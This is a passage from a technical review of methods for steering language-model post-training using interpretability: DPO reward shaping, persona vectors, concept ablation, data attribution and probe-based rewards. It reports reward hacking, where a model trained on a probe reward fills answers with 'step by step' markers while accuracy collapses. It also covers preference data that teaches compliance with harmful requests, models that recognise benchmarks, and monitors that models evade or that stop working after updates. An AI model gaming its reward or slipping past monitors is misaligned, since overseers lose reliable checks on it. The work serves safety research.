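The experiments use DPO, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. With the concept explained away, the loss for a pair becomes

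−log σ(βΔ + λΔS)

where σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and ΔS is how much more strongly the preferred answer expresses the concept. The pair's push on the weights is proportional to σ(−βΔ − λΔS). At the start of training Δ is zero, so without a correction the push is 0.5. If λΔS is 3, because annotators preferred the more pirate-like answer, the push drops to 0.05. If they rejected the more pirate-like answer by the same margin, it rises to 0.95.

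Filtering can at most reduce an example's influence to zero, but with reward shaping, developers can increase λ further and teach the model more restraint than the data contain.

### Teaching a trait and then removing it

To test the four methods on a known fault, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers, and then with DPO. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to show a trait. For about 5% of the DPO prompts, they generated new pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral.

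For each trait, they also computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for neutral answers from the average activations for answers with the trait. They measured how well the direction detected the trait using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect detection. They also rated, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly the trait appeared when they added the direction to the model's activations.

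| Trait | Detection (F1) | Effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cheerfulness | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Formality | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Overconfidence | 0.97 | 1.60 |

The same direction can thus be a good sensor and a weak actuator. It detected conflict avoidance almost perfectly but barely produced it.

The model learned every trait from the altered data. It mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of general benchmarks. All four methods reduced the traits when applied during DPO, though the amount varied by trait and method. Inoculation prompts, steering and reward shaping worked fairly consistently, but token filtering, which drops individual words from the training signal, was less reliable for every trait except the goblins.

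The word "goblin" defines the goblin trait, so a filter that drops that word removes most of what the model would learn. Formality is spread over long sentences, formal connectives, missing contractions and the use of "one" for "you". Many of the words involved score too low for the filter to drop, and the model still learns the style from their combined effect.

Token filtering worked much better on formatting. DPO had made bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and dashes more common, and Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove these habits one at a time. Token filtering and reward shaping brought the model closest to its formatting before DPO, with little loss of accuracy. But correcting one habit usually reduced the others too, because a probe for bold text, for example, partly detects decorated text in general. Using SAE features separated the habits better but removed less of each.

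### Forecasting what DPO will change

Developers do not know in advance which traits real data contain. Bhalla and colleagues therefore built a forecast for Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 models.

They trained an SAE on a model that had finished SFT but not DPO, and grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. They then sorted the preference pairs into 512 topics according to which features appeared in either answer. Within each topic, they measured whether a feature cluster was active more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset. Sorting by the difference between the answers instead would have guaranteed a difference in every topic.

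After running DPO, they had the old and new models answer prompts from Dolci and compared the changes in feature activity with the forecast. The R² was 0.9, meaning the forecast accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes across feature clusters, not that it was right about 90% of behaviours. This figure covers changes in SAE features on prompts like those in the training data, and a forecast can correlate highly with the observed changes while getting their overall size wrong.

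A second forecast predicted how the answers would change for particular kinds of prompt, with an R² of 0.58. The researchers consider this unsurprising, because a prompt cluster often makes up only about 0.1% of the data and may be too rare to change the model noticeably.

The audit also found that some Dolci pairs teach models to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* quotes a prompt in which the user sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks a rogue AI to find a dealer in a particular substance. The preferred answer plays along, while the rejected one refuses. As forecast, the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire could trace this change to the data because Ai2's open pipeline let it inspect individual pairs and compare models from before and after DPO.

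Other clusters produced habits that hardly anyone would think to test for. After DPO, the model praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, invented links to resources on sensitive topics, and recognised which benchmark a question came from. It also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

### Correcting the real dataset

Reward shaping was the most reliable way to restore refusals. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, it fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, and it kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so Bhalla and colleagues left it out of this comparison.

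The researchers first steered the model's activations on the preferred answers to try to make it learn more refusal. Afterwards the refusal direction, which served as the actuator, had less effect on the model, even when they recomputed it. Steering on the rejected answers worked better. In the harmful pairs the rejected answer is often a refusal, and DPO lowers its probability. Adding the refusal direction while the model processes that answer accounts for part of what the model would otherwise learn from the pair, which leaves less for training to change in the weights.

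The narrower habits were harder to remove. For four of them, the best method lowered the average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. For fan fiction, the researchers used a text search to remove matching examples from the DPO data, but DPO still strengthened the habit. They found a larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data, so the model may have learned the habit there and DPO may have amplified it through related examples.

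General sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, was high before DPO and barely changed during it. Raising λ returned it to its level before DPO, and raising λ further only reduced accuracy. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had more success with sycophancy that arises from the preference data as a whole. They reduced it in models with 7 to 32 billion weights by penalising the model when its preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction. This worked without changing the data, where methods that altered only the data or the loss had failed.

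### Persona vectors and preventative steering

The "evil" direction in the gradient experiment was a persona vector, a type of vector that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Grant and colleagues describe the method, researchers prompt a model to answer questions once with a trait and once with its opposite, then subtract the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first. They can use the resulting vector v to monitor the trait, or suppress the trait by subtracting v from the activations while the model writes.

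Preventative steering adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards:

h′ = h + εv

Steering changes the activations h at one layer to h′ = h + εv, where v is the trait vector and ε sets its strength. If fitting the data requires one unit of the trait and the vector supplies 0.75, the weights only need to learn the remaining 0.25. If the vector supplies more than one unit, training pushes the weights away from the trait. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to ε is the sum over all tokens of v · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The loss is therefore lowest at the ε where training switches from strengthening the trait to weakening it.

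Grant and colleagues found this lowest point at a strength of about 0.75. But when they trained at a strength of 1, the malice score still reached 63.3, compared with 91.7 without steering. The score was 33.3 at a strength of 2 and 2.8 at a strength of 9. The direction of the push at the start of training therefore doesn't determine how much of the trait the model ends up with.

Strong steering also interferes with learning harmless traits. When the malicious answers were all in capital letters, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals after ordinary training, but only 50.8% after training with a steering strength of 2. Inoculation prompting with three alternating prompts gave a similar share (54.8%) and lowered the malice score about as much. A single fixed prompt suppressed malice almost completely but also blocked the model from learning to write in capitals.

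The two methods differed more when the model was already malicious. Compared with undefended training on the same data, preventative steering lowered the score by 61.0 points, while the three prompts lowered it by 0.7. Steering failed for some traits. With it, the same Qwen model's hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

A measurement on the untrained model can predict some failures of the defence. Grant and colleagues added a persona vector and checked whether the gradient along the trait then pointed towards weakening it. They correctly predicted that the "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector would do little against malice. At a strength of 5, the "evil" vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered malice only from 91.7 to 81.4. In other cases, the gradient pointed towards weakening the trait but the defence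 was weak.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering affects refusals in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, strength 3 | Sycophancy data, no steering | Sycophancy data, strength 3 |
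|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above. Much of the change in refusals may have come from protecting them, since the hallucination data had apparently weakened them. With the sycophancy data, the larger Qwen model's HarmBench result ended where it started, but its compliance with unsafe requests in another safety test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed these changes. Each figure comes from a single run.

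### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues also introduced in 2025, takes the concept away during training instead of supplying it. For a concept with a single direction u of length 1, it replaces the activations h with

h − (u · h) u

This removes the concept from both what later layers receive and the gradient that flows back, so training cannot use that direction. Deleting the direction only from the gradient would leave the concept in the forward computation.

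*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with other methods in nine experiments on five model families. Each dataset taught a desired trait, such as answering in French, together with an undesired one, such as giving harmful advice. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The best average trade-offs came from training with a small add-on network that already produces the undesired trait, then discarding that network, though the uncertainty was large. For traits that a prompt could not elicit, concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting.

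Ablation also leaves information from which later layers can recover the concept. Fel and colleagues applied a related method, LEACE, to one layer of an image model throughout training, to hide whether a bird's background was land or water. A linear probe fitted afterwards could barely tell the backgrounds apart at that layer, scoring 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within the next two layers. LEACE had equalised the average activations for the two backgrounds but not how the activations varied around those averages.

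### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Developers can also search for the cause of a fault after the fault appears. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) studies OLMo 2 7B, which refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied after DPO if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

They took 150 such prompts and ran both models' answers through the SFT model. They subtracted the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers to get a vector for the change in behaviour. For each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result aligned with that vector. They then changed the data and repeated the DPO training.

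| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Swapping the two answers in a preference pair makes the pair push the model the opposite way, which gives developers the negative weight that a data mixture cannot provide. Swapping slightly reduced accuracy in mathematics, but removing pairs caused no such loss on the tests that were run.

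Once the vector existed, ranking the dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model acting as judge. Removing 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour more when the vector ranked them than when either alternative did, though both alternatives did better at the smallest number of removals. The method provides feedback between training runs, not within one, because the vector comes from comparing the models before and after DPO. The data can therefore be corrected only after a full run.

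### Forecasts from average activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to avoid that delay for data that look harmless to people and language models. Before training the model on the candidate data, they run it on each example and average the activations at the last token across examples. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and count how often the suspected behaviour appears. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite animal, place or leader.

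| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third is in the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also lowered the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning itself seems to have caused that drop. A fixed addition to the activations would not reproduce such an effect. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over a range of multiples, but someone making a real forecast would not know which multiple to choose.

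The forecast for the panda data took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for the training run. This speed makes forecasting useful for screening many datasets, as long as developers do not take a low forecast as proof of safety.

### Measurements that would close the loop

Acting on these forecasts is a form of feedforward control. Developers can make corrections before the first training step instead of waiting for a problem to appear, but the method has no way to detect a wrong forecast. In its account of the forecasting work, Goodfire says it plans to extend its tools to training runs in progress, with live views of which concepts are growing or shrinking.

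The simplest such measurement is how often a concept appears when the current model answers a fixed set of prompts. If a concept should stay at its level before DPO, the reference trajectory is flat, so there is no need to decide how strong the concept should be partway through training, which is usually difficult.

The exponential tilt also shows how large the correction should be. In the earlier example, suppose the pirate answer actually earns 0.3 more reward, but the developers estimate 0.2 and subtract that. The remaining 0.1 multiplies the odds of pirate speech by e, raising its share of answers from 10% to 23%. The log-odds have risen by 1, and multiplying that by β gives 0.1, the amount still to subtract. This calculation is accurate only once training has reached the tilted distribution. Halfway there, it gives too small a correction, so the developers would have to repeat it and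 allow for the delay.

A controller that measures concepts with the same SAE or direction it uses for correction would miss a trait that has moved elsewhere, so it also needs a separate test of behaviour, such as a judge that reads the answers. It also needs to remeasure its actuator's strength, which can weaken during training. In Grant and colleagues' run with preventative steering, the gradient's alignment with the trait went from −0.023 at the start to −0.004 at the end, so most of the push against the trait had disappeared. The refusal direction in the Dolci experiments also lost some of its effect during training.

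Fel and colleagues found that penalising a model for using a concept worked better when they updated the concept's direction during training. They trained an image model to classify birds in pictures where every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, and penalised it for relying on the background. When they kept the background direction fixed, the model moved the background information to a new direction that the penalty didn't affect. When they measured the direction again every 50 steps, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%. With longer intervals, the model's reliance on the background could grow back between measurements. How often developers need to measure depends on the learning rate and on how much the model could still lower its loss by using the background.

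## Internal signals that can be read but do not steer training

Many of the corrections in the last two sections moved the model in the intended direction, though they had limits. In 2026 other researchers found internal signals that they could read accurately but that did not make the model better. These failures look alike, but they can have different causes that need different repairs. The signal may accompany success without causing it, or the developers may have no input that changes it. The updates may be too small. The sensor may be out of date or measure too little of what matters.

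### Signals that accompany success without producing it

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* takes its name from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The researchers studied Octo-Base, a model that controls simulated robots, and found SAE features whose activity correlated with success in a small pilot. Without training the model, they sampled several short action sequences and had the robot carry out the one with the highest feature score. The selected sequences scored far higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. It succeeded in all four with the unmodified model, and in three with the researchers' sampler when the feature score was not used.

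Choosing sequences at random also gave one success in four, so switching between sequences may have lowered the success rate, with the features adding nothing useful. With only four episodes, a gap of three successes to one in the sampler's favour would arise about one time in four even if the feature score made no difference. The experiment also does not show what would happen if the model's weights changed in response to the reward.

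Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) did train on such a reward in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, using the Countdown puzzle from the section on curricula and a model with half a billion weights. After 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Using the probe to pick one of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

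They then used the probe's score as the only reward in two runs, one starting from this model and the other from the model before reinforcement learning. An exact checker graded the answers without influencing training. It gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong one and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Trained model: probe | Trained model: checker | Earlier model: probe | Earlier model: checker |
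|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

On held-out puzzles, the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in one run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the other. The probe had learned to detect orderly reasoning as well as correctness, because the two tended to occur together. In the second run, every response eventually contained at least three stock markers of orderly reasoning, such as "step by step", compared with 15% of responses after ordinary training. One response began with a promise to analyse the puzzle step by step and then used the number 97 twice, which the rules forbid. These runs also had a KL penalty, but *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that such a penalty does not repair an exploitable reward.

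Two reward designs avoided the collapse, and both kept the checker. One multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The other used the probe only to choose four of every eight answers for the update, and the checker supplied the reward. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% with the first design and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone, and neither gain was statistically reliable. Yeung and Ramaswamy also proposed using the probe for the baseline that training subtracts from the reward. This could reduce noise without changing which answers training favours, but they did not test it. All three designs need a checker, so they do not help with tasks without one, where an internal reward would be most valuable.

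A much less accurate probe has worked as a reward. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write useful exercises, meaning ones that another model solves in one to three of eight attempts. Their probe read a frozen copy of the exercise writer, as in RLFR, and a separate program rejected invalid exercises. For programming exercises aimed at a solver with 3 billion weights, the probe's accuracy, averaged over useful and useless exercises, was only 65%. The share of useful exercises still rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, measured by the solver's real attempts. The exercises also became less varied, with the share about sorting growing from 32% to 74%. A moderately accurate probe can thus work, as in the earlier experiment on tampering with tests, provided that the text that raises its score is also better.

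### Readable signals without a working input

In control theory, a quantity can be observable and still not respond to the available inputs. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes such a case in Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. On logic questions, a probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758. Part of this performance came from recognising hard questions, but in 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time.

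Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the activations, and none consistently raised success. One of them, an adapter trained by reinforcement learning, raised its reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size.

Kirin next tried to create the missing link by training a small set of added weights so that adding a fixed direction went with correct answers and subtracting it went with wrong ones. On 90 held-out questions, adding the direction changed the success rate by 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.050. In a control trained with the signs shuffled, the change was −0.011. The interval still allows a gain of five percentage points, and training lasted only 147 steps, so this is weak evidence that no such link can form. Both sets of added weights also lowered ordinary accuracy, by 9.4 and 7.2 points.

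A good probe direction can be useless for steering. Suppose two activations, p and q, are both higher by 1 on average when the answer will be correct. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in p and 0.1 in q, and later layers use only p. The best linear probe weights each activation by its difference in means divided by its variance, so it gives q 100 times the weight of p. Pushing along the probe's direction therefore mostly changes q, which later layers ignore. The gradient of the output would point along p alone.

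Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found this sort of division between detecting a concept and changing a model's behaviour. They studied ten language models and 15 tasks, such as telling male from female pronouns or one language from another. Directions from average activations detected a concept best, while directions from average gradients changed behaviour most. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had the weakest effect on behaviour of all the methods.

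The directions that score best at detection therefore do not score best at intervention. When both kinds acted on activations, directions built from gradients had about twice the effect of those built from activations, although this advantage largely disappeared without a choice of layer. The study compares the directions' scores rather than the angles between them, so it does not show how far apart they point. The strongest interventions changed the weights, so their directions do not lie in activation space. Position may also explain some of the gap, because the activation methods read the model after the relevant word appears, while an intervention must act before it. Choosing SAE features at the earlier position raised their average effect on the target word's probability only from 0.050 to 0.075.

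Some internal directions do work as control inputs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the SAE features that GRPO had strengthened in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and added their directions to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the model trained with GRPO. Random directions had no comparable effect. Most of the gain was in formatting. Accuracy with the format ignored changed much less, so the features were much less effective as an input for reasoning than for presentation.

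### Updates too small to move the signal

A useful signal can also stay flat because training hardly changes the model. One practitioner trained Qwen3.5-4B on school mathematics with GRPO and added a reward for SAE features that were more active in correct answers. After 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, accuracy was still 64% and the feature score was slightly negative. Gradient clipping, which the practitioner first suspected, had never taken effect, because the logged gradient norms never exceeded 0.5 and the clipping threshold was 1.

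Raising the learning rate to 0.000003 at step 232 made the model change more. Its KL divergence from the original model, which had stuck at 0.018, rose to 0.108. The feature score also rose, and accuracy reached 83% at step 400. The lower rate had worked in a smaller experiment, so a learning rate that is high enough in one set-up may be too low in another. This was a single run, and it also rewarded correct answers directly. Measuring how much the features contributed would require a second run at the higher rate without the feature reward.

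Training also stalls if the reward barely distinguishes one answer from another. Wolf and colleagues therefore measured how much the probe's reward varied across exercises before training the model. The variance was 0.12 to 0.15 for programming and 0.01 to 0.03 for mathematics, and the programming runs improved more. But the comparison covers only four probes, and within each subject the probe with the larger variance did not produce the larger gain. GRPO also scales rewards within each group, which magnifies small differences and any noise in them. Low variance is therefore a concern mainly when the differences in reward are no larger than the probe's errors.

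Wolf and colleagues also tried using the true signal as the reward, measuring it by running the solver eight times on each exercise during training. The share of useful exercises reached only 14.0%, compared with 20.0% with the probe. One likely reason is that the true label is either yes or no, and mostly no at the start, while the probe gives each valid exercise its own approximate score.

### Sensors that go out of date

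*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest test of whether probes still work after a model is changed. Duan fitted probes at six layers of two language models, changed the models in 12 ways and applied the same probes again. Storing the weights at lower precision did little harm. After fine-tuning, between 43 and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, depending on the type of fine-tuning, and about one in seven fell below 0.70. Across all the changes, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

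In most cases the changed models still contained the information. New probes fitted to them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases Duan checked. Duan also repaired old probes without labels by running the old and new models on the same texts, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though Duan counted a case as repaired once the probe regained half of its lost performance or scored above 0.70. The cases also share two models and four datasets, so they are far from independent.

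*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much less damage to probes. Each of four base models had two successors, one trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning and one trained to follow instructions. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC of the probes trained on the base models changed by at most 0.027 on the main test. A turn of 35 degrees alone would leave cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation between the two groups, which can be enough to keep ranking unsafe requests above safe ones. The result is consistent with Duan's, because Tsatsos used the same set of requests as Duan's most stable probe.

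AUROC measures only how well a probe's scores rank one class above another, but a control loop also depends on the size of the scores staying comparable after each update. Suppose a probe gives unsafe requests a score of 0.9 and safe ones 0.5, and after an update the scores are 0.6 and 0.2. The AUROC is 1 both times because unsafe requests still score higher than safe ones. But a controller that acts on scores above 0.7 would now do nothing, and a penalty proportional to the score would shrink even though the model behaves as before.

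How quickly a probe loses accuracy depends on the stage and method of training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that a linear map with an offset restored them in all nine cases. Probes lose accuracy more slowly late in pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe that forecasts benchmark results kept an AUROC of about 0.74 between steps 400,000 and 2,627,000 of a model with 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning often changes activations very little. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted a probe before reinforcement learning and used it afterwards, and its AUROC fell by only 0.029. RLFR's probes also worked on the trained model.

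Training a model against a probe tests the probe more harshly than training the model on something else. A fixed probe's reading can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, as in the bird experiment by Fel and colleagues, so *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also tests probes that are trained further after each update to the model.

Results are also mixed for SAEs reused after further training. Tsatsos cites a test on Mistral-7B in which an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, against 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. For a small Gemma model, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training one SAE on activations from 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run together. This makes features comparable over time, but the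 SAE is available only after the run, too late to guide it. They also found that about 86% of the strengthening of features occurred in the first 50 steps, so a controller that took measurements every 100 steps would have missed most of it.

Dingeto's remedy changes the model instead of the probe, training small linear predictors along with the model so that chosen content stays readable. In Pythia-160M, this raised the AUROC of fresh probes from about 0.78 to between 0.97 and 0.99, and any increase in language-modelling loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Developers must choose the content beforehand, so the method does not help with traits they have not thought of.

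### Sensors that cover too little

A probe can be up to date and still respond to only part of what matters. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language. Using such a probe as a training penalty would discourage the model from discussing subjects that sound harmful at all.

How developers train a trait into a model also affects whether their tools can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) gave models with about a billion weights one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then searched for the quirks with four tools, including activation oracles and methods that translate activations into likely words, and success varied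 widely between training methods. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the normal DPO data, and harder still when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. SAEs gave too little signal to include in the main comparison.

Most tests of interpretability tools use models fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples, where quirks are easier to find than after ordinary post-training. Developers who want to steer ordinary post-training should therefore test a sensor on a planted trait that the model learned as it would from real data.

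Behavioural tests can be too narrow in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not. A controller with that test as its only sensor would have registered success and stopped training.

### Measurements that tell the failures apart

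| Possible failure | What to measure | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The signal only accompanies success | Real success on new answers from the current model, next to the probe's score | The score rises and success on the same task does not |
| No working input | Behaviour after pushes of several strengths, compared with random pushes of the same size | No more effect than random pushes |
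| Updates too small | KL from the starting model, change in the weights, gradient length against the clipping threshold | Hardly any change until the learning rate rises |
| Sensor out of date | AUROC of a fresh probe on the current model | The fresh probe works and the old one does not |
| Sensor covers too little | Success on a test built from different cases | Real improvement on the familiar cases only |

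It makes sense to check the size of the updates first, because the reward can't be judged from a model that has not changed. These measurements take little extra work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends measuring the KL divergence on neutral text every 25 to 50 steps. Real success should be measured about as often. In the Countdown run that started from the trained model, the probe and the checker agreed for about 30 steps. A check every 20 steps would have shown a small decline at step 40, before the steep fall by step 60.

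The push test, which adds a probe's direction to the activations, can miss how training on that probe will affect the model. Pushing along the Countdown probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy before the probe served as a reward, yet training on that reward changed the model drastically. Training can change the probe's reading by changing any weight, whereas a push acts only on activations. Before a long run, developers should therefore also try a short run at each of two learning rates and record both the signal and actual task success.

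Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the push after the collapse. This time, pushing along the probe's direction raised accuracy by 8 points more than pushing along a random one. They interpret this as a sign that training made a previously passive direction partly causal. But with about 100 puzzles, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

Most of these negative results come from samples too small to rule out modest gains. Suppose a model succeeds about half the time and a method adds 5 percentage points. Detecting this gain in four out of five experiments, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,570 independent answers with the method and as many without it. A 10-point gain takes about 390 of each. Using the same questions for both conditions reduces these numbers, but four robot episodes or 90 logic questions can reveal only large effects. The Countdown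 collapse was large enough to detect, but it comes from one run per starting point, on one task and a very small model.
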